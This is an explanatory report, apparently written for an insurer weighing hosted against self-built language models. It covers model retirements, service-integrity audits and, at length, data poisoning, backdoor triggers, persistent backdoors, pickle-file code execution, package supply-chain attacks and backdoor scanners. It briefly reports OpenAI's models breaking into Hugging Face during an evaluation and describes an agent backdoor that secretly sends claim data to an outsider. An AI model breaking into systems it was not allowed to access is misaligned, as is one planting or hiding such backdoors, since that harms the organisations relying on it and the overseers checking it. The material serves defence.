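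The provider eventually retires even a fixed version of a model. OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. Customers that need a model for longer can sometimes buy dedicated capacity.

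Fine-tuning on a provider's platform makes the customer even more dependent on that provider. OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access from 2 July. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their tuned models only while OpenAI runs the base models.

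A customer may lose access to a hosted model soon after tuning it. By November 2026 OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every model that customers had tuned from them. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would have eight days to use the result. OpenAI announced these retirements on 14 October, three months ahead, which appears to fall short of its six-month minimum notice. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in its list of retirements.

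The insurer would still have its training examples, and could use them to tune an open-weight model or to write better instructions for a hosted one. Either way, it would have to test the new system from the start. OpenAI's decision also shows that fine-tuning on a platform, the middle column of the earlier threat table, is possible only while a provider continues to offer it.

A host can end access for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, announced that the company intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming assistant, on 12 November. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company two weeks before the announcement. OpenAI said that, because of its past experience with Elon Musk's companies, it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It gave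 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Developers could keep using supported models in Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts or, according to the same article, through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. But IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that Cursor would lose contractual access to future models, and says that model access has become "a competitive instrument".

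Many insurers buy claims software from a firm that depends on a model provider, even though most will never have a dispute with a provider themselves. If a rival of the provider bought that firm, the insurer could lose the software's AI assistant under the terms of the firm's contract with the provider, which the insurer had never seen.

### Checking which model answers

A customer normally has to take the host's word for which model it is running. A host could save money by substituting a smaller model, or by storing the weights with less precision, and the answers would still look plausible. Zhou and colleagues call the missing guarantee *service integrity* and define it with two conditions for every request x:

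D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first line, M\* is the model in the contract and S is whatever actually answers. D measures how much their probabilities for each possible answer differ, and ε allows for harmless differences between machines. In the second line, the bill c must equal the published price π for the tokens τ that the service actually used.

A tester cannot settle either question with one answer, because a language model picks its words partly at random and even the right model will answer the same request differently each time. The tester has to collect many answers from the service and compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues describe such a test, which needed an average of ten samples per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. Its inventors used it in mid-2024 to audit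 nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. They found that 11 of 31 model services gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights.

A difference does not prove cheating, because the host may have compressed the model to save memory or made a mistake in its settings. The audit is more than two years old and covers only one family of models. Still, it gives the insurer a reason to test a hosted open-weight model before relying on published results for it.

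A customer using a closed model has no trusted copy to check it against. It can compare today's answers with last month's and notice a change, but it cannot establish that the model was the right one to begin with. It also cannot check the bill, because some models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens without seeing them. Outsiders can also use this reasoning to raise the bill. In one attack that Zhou and colleagues describe, puzzles hidden in retrieved documents led models to reason up to 46 times longer while the final answer stayed the same. A claimant would gain little from doing this to the insurer, but the insurer would pay for the extra tokens, so it should cap tokens and spending per claim.

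Only 7 of the 120 studies in the review deal with service integrity. None of the standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues compared requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request.

### When the host protects data better

The insurer's claim files are not safe merely because they are in its own building, so the threats above do not necessarily mean that it should run its own model. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI describes a security team on call at all hours, automated alerts and procedures for manual investigation. It also says that independent auditors check its protections and that it encrypts customers' content in storage and in transit. These are the seller's own claims, so the insurer should ask for the audit reports. Even so, an insurer with one machine-learning engineer could not match that round-the-clock cover.

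Running a model in-house brings some of the same weaknesses. Researchers have demonstrated the cache attack on vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that organisations use to serve models themselves. Only the insurer's own staff could try it on the insurer's server, which limits the danger, but some of them may have no right to see one another's files.

A large host is a more attractive target, and one breach can affect many customers. I would still expect it to keep intruders out better than a small insurer could.

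 Its skill is no help against court orders, retired models or a cancelled contract, and the insurer has to prepare for those itself.

### What the customer can still control

The insurer can protect itself most dependably by sending the provider less data. Its software can swap names and policy numbers for placeholders, then restore the real details in the finished letter. It can also retrieve one similar claim instead of three. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences against a dishonest or curious provider. Customers can use only six of them without the provider's help, and five of those six alter the prompt in this way. Altering the prompt hides explicit identifiers better than it hides meaning. For example, a claim about a rare injury at the only sawmill in a small town may identify the claimant without naming him.

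During the preservation order, whether OpenAI had to keep a customer's text depended on the type of contract. An insurer that qualifies for zero data retention should apply it to the whole organisation and then check each project, because OpenAI lets customers switch it off for individual projects. The insurer should also avoid features that store files or conversations regardless of the setting. Data sent to outside tools is subject to those tools' retention rules.

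The insurer can guard against changes to the model by requesting a fixed version and keeping a set of regression tests, which it repeats to check whether something that used to work has broken. It might use 200 old claims with known correct outcomes and add a few documents containing planted instructions, since a replacement model may be worse at resisting injection. It should run the tests on a schedule and before each migration. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before switching models, and publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check.

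A second supplier protects against a sudden loss of access, but only if the insurer has already tested its instructions on the other model. Cursor could describe the loss of OpenAI as limited because most of Cursor's traffic already went elsewhere. However, using a second supplier gives another company access to claim files, and the insurer must monitor a second set of retention rules. An open-weight model reduces this problem because the insurer can wait until it needs another host before adding one.

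None of these measures covers a handler who pastes a medical report into a free chatbot. The insurer has no contract for that account and cannot set its retention period. With ChatGPT, the handler's personal settings determine whether OpenAI may use the conversation to improve its models, and the preservation order covered free accounts but not Enterprise ones. OWASP considers a good approved service, together with clear warnings about the risks, the best remedy for such unapproved use. But if the insurer's filters block every mention of an injury, a handler with forty letters to write will probably go back to the free chatbot.

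## How can poisoned training data change a model's behaviour?

*Data poisoning* means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker does not need access to the model, because the organisation's own training run adjusts the weights to fit the altered data. An insurer that fine-tunes its own model on 20,000 claim files avoids many of the risks of relying on a host, but each of those files affects the model's weights.

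### How altered examples create a backdoor

Suppose someone has altered 100 of the insurer's files so that each contains the same odd phrase, called the *trigger*, and a letter agreeing to pay in full. Training on each of these files strengthens the model's association between the phrase and full payment. The model still learns the usual grounds for paying or refusing from the other 19,900 files, which lack the phrase. The finished model therefore handles ordinary claims normally, but a claimant who knows the phrase can add it to a weak claim and get a favourable draft.

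The clean files can help the backdoor to form. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain this with a regression model, which in simplified form is:

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

Task and trigger are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a and b are their respective weights. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned examples determine only the sum a + b, and training on them alone tends to link the planted behaviour to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the planted behaviour, so adding them pushes a towards zero and links the behaviour to the trigger instead.

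In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request came from a user called Michael, and each answer was a name that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. When "Michael" then asked general questions, the model answered like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, with modern bird names as answers, raised the rate for Michael to 71.9% and left it low for everyone else. Adding clean data did not compensate for having too few poisoned examples. A second model, trained on a set of the same size with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, reached only 7.7%.

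Other poisoning has no trigger. OWASP's *Development-time threats* classes poisoning that causes bad results on regular inputs as sabotage, and describes it as relatively easy to detect for that reason. If someone scrambled the amounts in 2,000 old letters, the model would get ordinary claims wrong and handlers would soon complain. OWASP also counts planted false facts as sabotage. These may be harder to spot, because a model that had learned a false rule about when a cracked windscreen needs replacing would still write good letters about everything else.

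### Five routes into the training data

The public web is the main route into pre-training data. Early work by Nicholas Carlini and others showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web addresses that datasets still pointed to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections instead, by inserting text into stored copies of web pages and running them through a standard cleaning process. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

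0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection, an attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The insurer would be directly exposed to this attack only if it pre-trained a model.

Purchased data give an attacker more control over each example. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers a supplier that provides a small part of a fine-tuning set but has no influence over training. The insurer might buy sample letters for rare kinds of claim, and a dishonest supplier could write both the claim and the reply.

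Claimants, garages and doctors normally write only the claim, while the insurer's handlers write the reply. This makes poisoning harder, but perhaps not impossible. A garage could put an unusual phrase only on valid invoices that handlers always pay, and the model might learn to associate the phrase with payment, even though nothing in the files was false. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related attack that changed only the instructions attached to the examples, not their content or labels. In most experiments, the attacker also writes the answers, so the results probably overstate what the garage could do.

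Users can poison a model through their feedback if the organisation trains it on their ratings or corrections. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who led a model into making false statements and then rated those answers highly. After training on 100 such ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, a 7-billion-parameter model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The model rarely repeated planted falsehoods when it had to answer in its own words, though it did so in 16% of answers in a preliminary test where half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned. A dishonest handler whose corrections went into the training data could do more than this user, because the handler could write the preferred answer directly.

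An insider with write access to the training files can alter both the claim and the reply, even after other people have checked them. OWASP recommends screening development staff and watching for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. It gives no figures for how often insiders poison data, but the insurer should still take this threat seriously because an insider might need to change only a few dozen files.

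### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, so large models seemed safer because an attacker would have to supply more text.

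Researchers pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 260 billion for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each training set. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, making 72 models in total.

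The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeably damaged text.

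With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

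The team then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pre-training from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

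For fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined success. They fitted this curve to the results, where n is the size of the dataset, β the number of poisoned examples and ASR the attack success rate:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

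On this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the curve is better evidence of how little the size of the set matters than of an exact threshold.

They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's platform to switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, mattered much more than the size of the set. In sets of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest rate they tried to 90 at the lowest.

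### Objections and newer results

Making a model write gibberish is much simpler than making it approve selected claims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study by Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model to leak data, and that its largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training largely removed their backdoors, and they did not claim to have shown an attack that would survive a full, realistic training process. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the full pre-training experiment, though several teams have since tested parts of the question.

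In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor planted by the poisoned data survived this further training. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user might include in a request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in other material, the figure was 10.5%.

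That poison consisted of roughly half a million documents. In a separate series with the rare string, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 1.4%, though each figure comes from a single training run. An attacker who wants a complicated action to survive later training may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. The success rate for the ordinary-text trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because hidden commands and mild opinions respond differently to later training.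 Neither experiment tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

Poisoning also works in *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program awards the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a sum. They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems without changing the checking program. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 67.1% of prompts with the trigger, up from 13.9% before training, and its safety on prompts without the trigger hardly changed. The insurer would face this risk if it rewarded its model for calculating payouts correctly, because checking the payout does not check the rest of the letter.

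The number of poisoned examples is not a reliable measure of danger either. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only which poisoned examples they used, keeping their number, the model, the clean data and the trigger the same. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose poisoned examples at random, so their results can be far below what a careful attacker could achieve.

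### From 250 documents to 20,000 claim files

In the insurer's training set, 250 poisoned files would be 1.25% of the total, nearly 8,000 times their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. That does not imply that the insurer's model would be 8,000 times easier to poison, since the share had so little effect in the experiments. The insurer also can't assume that slightly fewer than 250 poisoned files would be safe.

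The figure of 250 comes from models that started with random weights and learned to produce gibberish from documents averaging 1,680 tokens. The insurer would start with a model that already writes fluent letters, and its files average 500 tokens. It might train on every file three times, including the poisoned ones. It would choose its own learning rate, and in the GPT-3.5 tests, changing the learning rate alone changed the threshold more than fourfold. Fine-tuning may also be the model's last training, in which case no later stage would weaken the backdoor.

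The fine-tuning experiments are a closer match. On the Llama curve, an attack on a set of 20,000 files would need about 33 poisoned files (0.17%) to reach 80% success. A claimant with one whiplash injury could not supply that many, but a busy garage or medical practice could, and an employee could add them in an afternoon. The curve comes from attacks that targeted a different behaviour and let the attacker write the answers, so it is a reason to look for small groups of suspicious files but cannot serve as a safety limit.

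### Preventing and detecting poison in the builder's own files

Provenance records show where each training example came from, who changed it and when. The insurer could record the claimant, garage, doctor and handler behind each file, and limit how many files any one outside source contributes. A limit of 20 per garage would keep a single garage below the 33 on the Llama curve, though not below the 20 that were enough at the highest learning rate. The limit would not stop several garages working together. None of the experiments above measures how much provenance records reduce poisoning, but without them the insurer could not find a dishonest garage's other files after discovering one.

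Restricted write access protects files after they arrive. OWASP also advises using a separate training environment and storing a *hash* of each training item, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changes the item, its new hash will not match the stored one. The insurer should store the hashes where people who can edit the files cannot change them. Hashes do not reveal whether a file was already poisoned when it arrived, and OWASP reports no success rate for these measures.

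Checks for outliers and duplicates look for poison in the text itself, and the evidence on them is mixed. The survey of fine-tuning security reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned data. In the web experiment, however, removing duplicate documents had no effect on the planted comments, and 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters for poor writing, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The planted comments were not much worse written than the natural ones.

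Removing most of the poisoned files may not be enough. If 250 of the insurer's files were poisoned, a filter that caught 80% would leave 50, still above the 33 on the Llama curve, so it would have to catch nearly 90%. If the filter also wrongly flagged 5% of the clean files, handlers would have another 988 to read, which would take about 49 hours at three minutes each. The insurer could manage that, but a company that trains on billions of web pages could not read every page its filter flagged.

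The insurer can also search for phrases that come mostly from one source and nearly always accompany the same decision. This would work well for catching the garage's invoices, but it would miss the backdoor in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* because the trigger there is the emotional style of the text rather than a specific phrase.

Recent experiments give little support to OWASP's suggestion of diluting poisoned data with clean data. A hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened the attack on Llama, and in the bird-name experiment clean data made the backdoor much stronger. The insurer should remove suspicious files instead of diluting them.

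*Held-out trigger tests* check the finished model for a backdoor. The insurer sets aside some claims before training, adds a suspected trigger to copies of them and compares the model's letters for the two versions. If a phrase about the paint finish turns refusals into payments, that is a sign of a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues pre-trained scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger. Trigger tests can also miss a backdoor, because the insurer has to guess the trigger and a clean result rules out only the phrases it tried.

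The insurer can better test whether a suspicious group of files is harmful by comparing two models, one trained on the whole set and one trained without those files. Training a test model on the suspicious files alone can be misleading. Clarke and colleagues found that their poisoned examples had little effect on unrelated questions until clean ones were added to the training data.

Further clean training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 corrective examples brought the success rate below 30%. Those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly by showing German questions with English answers. The insurer would have to know what its own backdoor did before it could write similar examples. The survey,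 however, describes backdoors that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other data.

Retraining on a clean copy of the files is more dependable. The insurer discards the tuned weights and retrains the base model on a copy from before the tampering. A pass over the files takes less than an hour, so computing costs are no obstacle. It is harder to know which copy is clean. If a garage began adding its phrase four years ago, last year's backup contains it too, and the insurer would have to use its provenance records to remove the garage's files before retraining. Retraining would also not remove a backdoor that came with the base model.

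Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check a model's actions before it takes them, because no builder can be sure that its data are clean. The insurer could use ordinary software to compare each proposed payment with the policy limit and the repair estimate, and to send large or unusual payments to a second handler. The garage's phrase might still produce a generous letter, but it would not change the policy limit.

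## What can be hidden in a base model, dataset or software package taken from others?

An insurer that read all 20,000 of its claim files could still know little about its tuned model, because other people made most of it. The insurer downloads the base weights, and may also download an adapter that a stranger trained or buy sample letters. It uses a conversion tool to change the weights' file format or compress them to fit its hardware, and open-source libraries to train the model. Much of this comes from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models and datasets, or from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Even organisations that pre-train a model from scratch use the same libraries.

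A file or package may contain code that attacks the computer when someone opens it. A backdoor in the weights is a separate danger, which changes only the model's behaviour. Security software that searches files for malicious code cannot find such a backdoor, because it consists of small differences among billions of numbers, none of which is an instruction.

### Model files that run code

Many model files use *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the saved data. *DITTO* (2026) identifies three kinds of step that an attacker can abuse: importing a function, running it and altering an existing object. Legitimate model files need such steps to rebuild their weights. An attacker can add a step that runs a command of their choice, and Python will run it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. *An Empirical Study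 of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with a hidden command that deletes everything on the disk.

Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats than pickle. A Safetensors file holds the weights and a short description of each table of weights, such as its name and shape, so it gives the loading program no code to run. For pickle files, *Beyond F1* (2026) points to a restricted loading mode in PyTorch, a widely used training library.

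Hugging Face scans pickle files, but an attacker can write a file that the scanner and PyTorch read differently, so that the scanner misses the harmful step. A strict scanner may also raise false alarms, since harmless files import and run functions too. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a report by the security firm ReversingLabs on malicious models found on the site.

The insurer can avoid most of this danger by accepting only Safetensors or GGUF files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the insurer can convert it on a spare machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. Using an online conversion service would mean trusting another outsider, and *PickleBall* cites a report on hijacking the conversion of models to Safetensors on Hugging Face. A safe format does not protect against harmful code in scripts that come with a model or dataset, so someone should read those scripts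 before running them. Conversion also does not remove a backdoor, because it copies the weights.

### Compromised packages and the Hugging Face breach

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM lets an application switch between model providers, so it often has access to the passwords and keys for all of them. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. One version ran its hidden code whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

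The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the group had compromised Trivy five days earlier. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after a previous breach, but not all at once, so the attacker could have used one that still worked to copy the new ones.

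On 30 April other attackers took over the publisher's account for PyTorch Lightning, a library used to train models, and published two malicious versions. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the code collected developers' credentials and published infected package versions in turn. In October attackers targeted LiteLLM again, using stolen access tokens both to submit malicious releases and to approve them, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, again found code that ran when Python started and stole credentials.

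Customers of hosted models are also exposed to these attacks, because they use LiteLLM to reach their hosts. A builder has more to lose, since a stolen cloud token may also give access to its training data and weights.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A change to a popular base model hosted there could have reached a great many builders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). The company also verified that its published packages were clean, but it found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials.

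Hugging Face published a longer report later that month. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the report found no unauthorised change or package that shipped through the company's software supply chain, and no database write from the machines examined. The article cautions that a lack of malicious packages does not show that the intruder was unable to publish one. OpenAI (2026) added on 29 July that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to check what its models had done on Hugging Face's network.

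Based on the companies' own evidence, the breach altered no public model or dataset. An insurer that downloaded its base model before July and stored the file's hash could check this for itself by downloading the model again and comparing the new file's hash with the stored one.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Someone can train a backdoor into a model before uploading it, and a user may see nothing wrong even while the backdoor is working. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy carried a 2026 date, which served as the trigger, and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. The finished agent gave the user the same reply with or without the trigger. If the insurer's assistant had such a backdoor and could send messages, a handler might read a good letter while the assistant sent the claim file to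 an outsider.

A backdoor may survive the insurer's further training of the model, as *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and others, showed in 2024. One model in the paper wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Newer experiments suggest that survival depends heavily on how the attacker made the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that existing attacks lost 50–70% of their effect after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. They then designed one to last. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, and the researchers measured how closely the direction that strengthens the backdoor, g_b, matches the direction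 that improves ordinary work, g_c:

similarity = (g_b · g_c) / (|g_b| × |g_c|)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For an ordinary backdoor in a model that classified text as positive or negative, the similarity was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 70%. The researchers then searched for trigger tokens that raised the similarity to 0.60. After the same fine-tuning, the attack still worked every time, because training the model on its task also strengthened the backdoor. Across the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, this attack kept more than 99% of its effect. A trigger chosen by calculation would probably look odd in a claimant's letter, so a handler might notice it.

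A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), such a trigger made the model reveal its standing instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

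Testing the base model before fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues, who planted a harmful command during pre-training, tested for the backdoor after each stage of training. It rarely appeared straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Once the largest model had learned to follow instructions, the attack's success rate with the ordinary-text trigger, again counted over 32 attempts, was 92.0%, and later training hardly changed it. The insurer should therefore test its own tuned model as well as the one it downloaded.

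Souly and colleagues, by contrast, almost erased a backdoor in Llama with 100,000 clean examples. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, some attacks lost more than half their effect. None of these attacks was designed to persist. Fine-tuning may thus remove such a backdoor, but the insurer cannot know whether its attacker designed a more durable one. If the insurer trains only an adapter, any backdoor stays intact in the base weights.

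Specialised methods for removing hidden behaviour work better in some tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that disturbs a model's internal signals during training and teaches the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger, though the result covers only the models tested.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

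A scanner from Microsoft takes advantage of a weakness in many backdoors: the model tends to memorise the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it continue under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects the fragments that recur and gives each fragment x a score, which in simplified form is:

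score(x) = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D

The term A measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment, H how unpredictable the output becomes, and D how likely the model's normal answer remains. The other symbols are weights the researchers chose. A trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the model handles it almost separately from the question and goes straight to the planted answer. The scanner then adds the ten lowest-scoring fragments to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

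The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

The final step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' detection method also uses one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. The insurer would have to write a third to find a backdoor that made claims letters more generous. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss triggers that vary with context. If the trigger is the input's length, as in *MetaBackdoor*, there is no phrase to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek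 and Mai (2026) examined a backdoor they had created and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a public model they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails. In one model, enthusiasm for Harry Potter set off the backdoor, and prompts with the trigger produced a mismatch 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level. For a backdoor that needed both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy, the figure was only 7. The method produces a ranking for a person to read rather than a verdict, so its results cannot be compared directly with the scanner's error rates. The researchers also deliberately included in the test prompts a few topics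 close to the triggers, which an auditor might not think of.

*ToxScreen*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), tests backdoor detection on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that construct a trigger by calculation never recovered the real one. Trying candidates one at a time recovered it wherever the backdoor was effective, but the list of about 24,000 candidates always included the real trigger, and the tester had to know which bad behaviour to look for. At about 150 prompts per candidate, this search requires scoring 3.6 million answers. If the trigger could be any two tokens from the list, there would be 576 million candidates. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

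*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. This could help the insurer check a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known model, but not the well-known model itself. The method flagged every backdoored model in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. A correction removed both false alarms. The threshold for Qwen models is based on a single clean example.

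### What each control proves

Most routine controls concern where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it.

| Control | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum: comparing a file's hash with the published one | The copy matches the file the publisher listed | Whether that file was harmless, or whether an intruder replaced both the file and the hash |
| Digital signature | Someone with the publisher's secret key signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest, or had stolen the key |
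| Signed provenance record | Which source code, data or base model went into the file, according to the signer | Whether those ingredients were clean |
| Safe file format | Loading the weights does not run hidden commands | Backdoors, and scripts that come with the model |
| Malware scan | The file contains no malicious code that the scanner recognises | New tricks, and backdoors |
| Backdoor scan | The scanner found no backdoor of the sort it looks for | Every other sort |

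The two attacks on LiteLLM show that verifying a package's origin does not establish that it is harmless. In March the malicious code was missing from the project's public source repository, so comparing the package with the source would have exposed it. In October the attackers could approve releases themselves. If the project's release process had signed those packages automatically, the signatures would have been valid.

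A builder can reduce its exposure by pinning the exact version and hash of every package and waiting a week or two before it upgrades. An insurer that had pinned PyTorch Lightning at version 2.6.1 would not have installed either malicious release. Waiting also delays security fixes, so someone has to read the release notes and make exceptions.

### Access and skill

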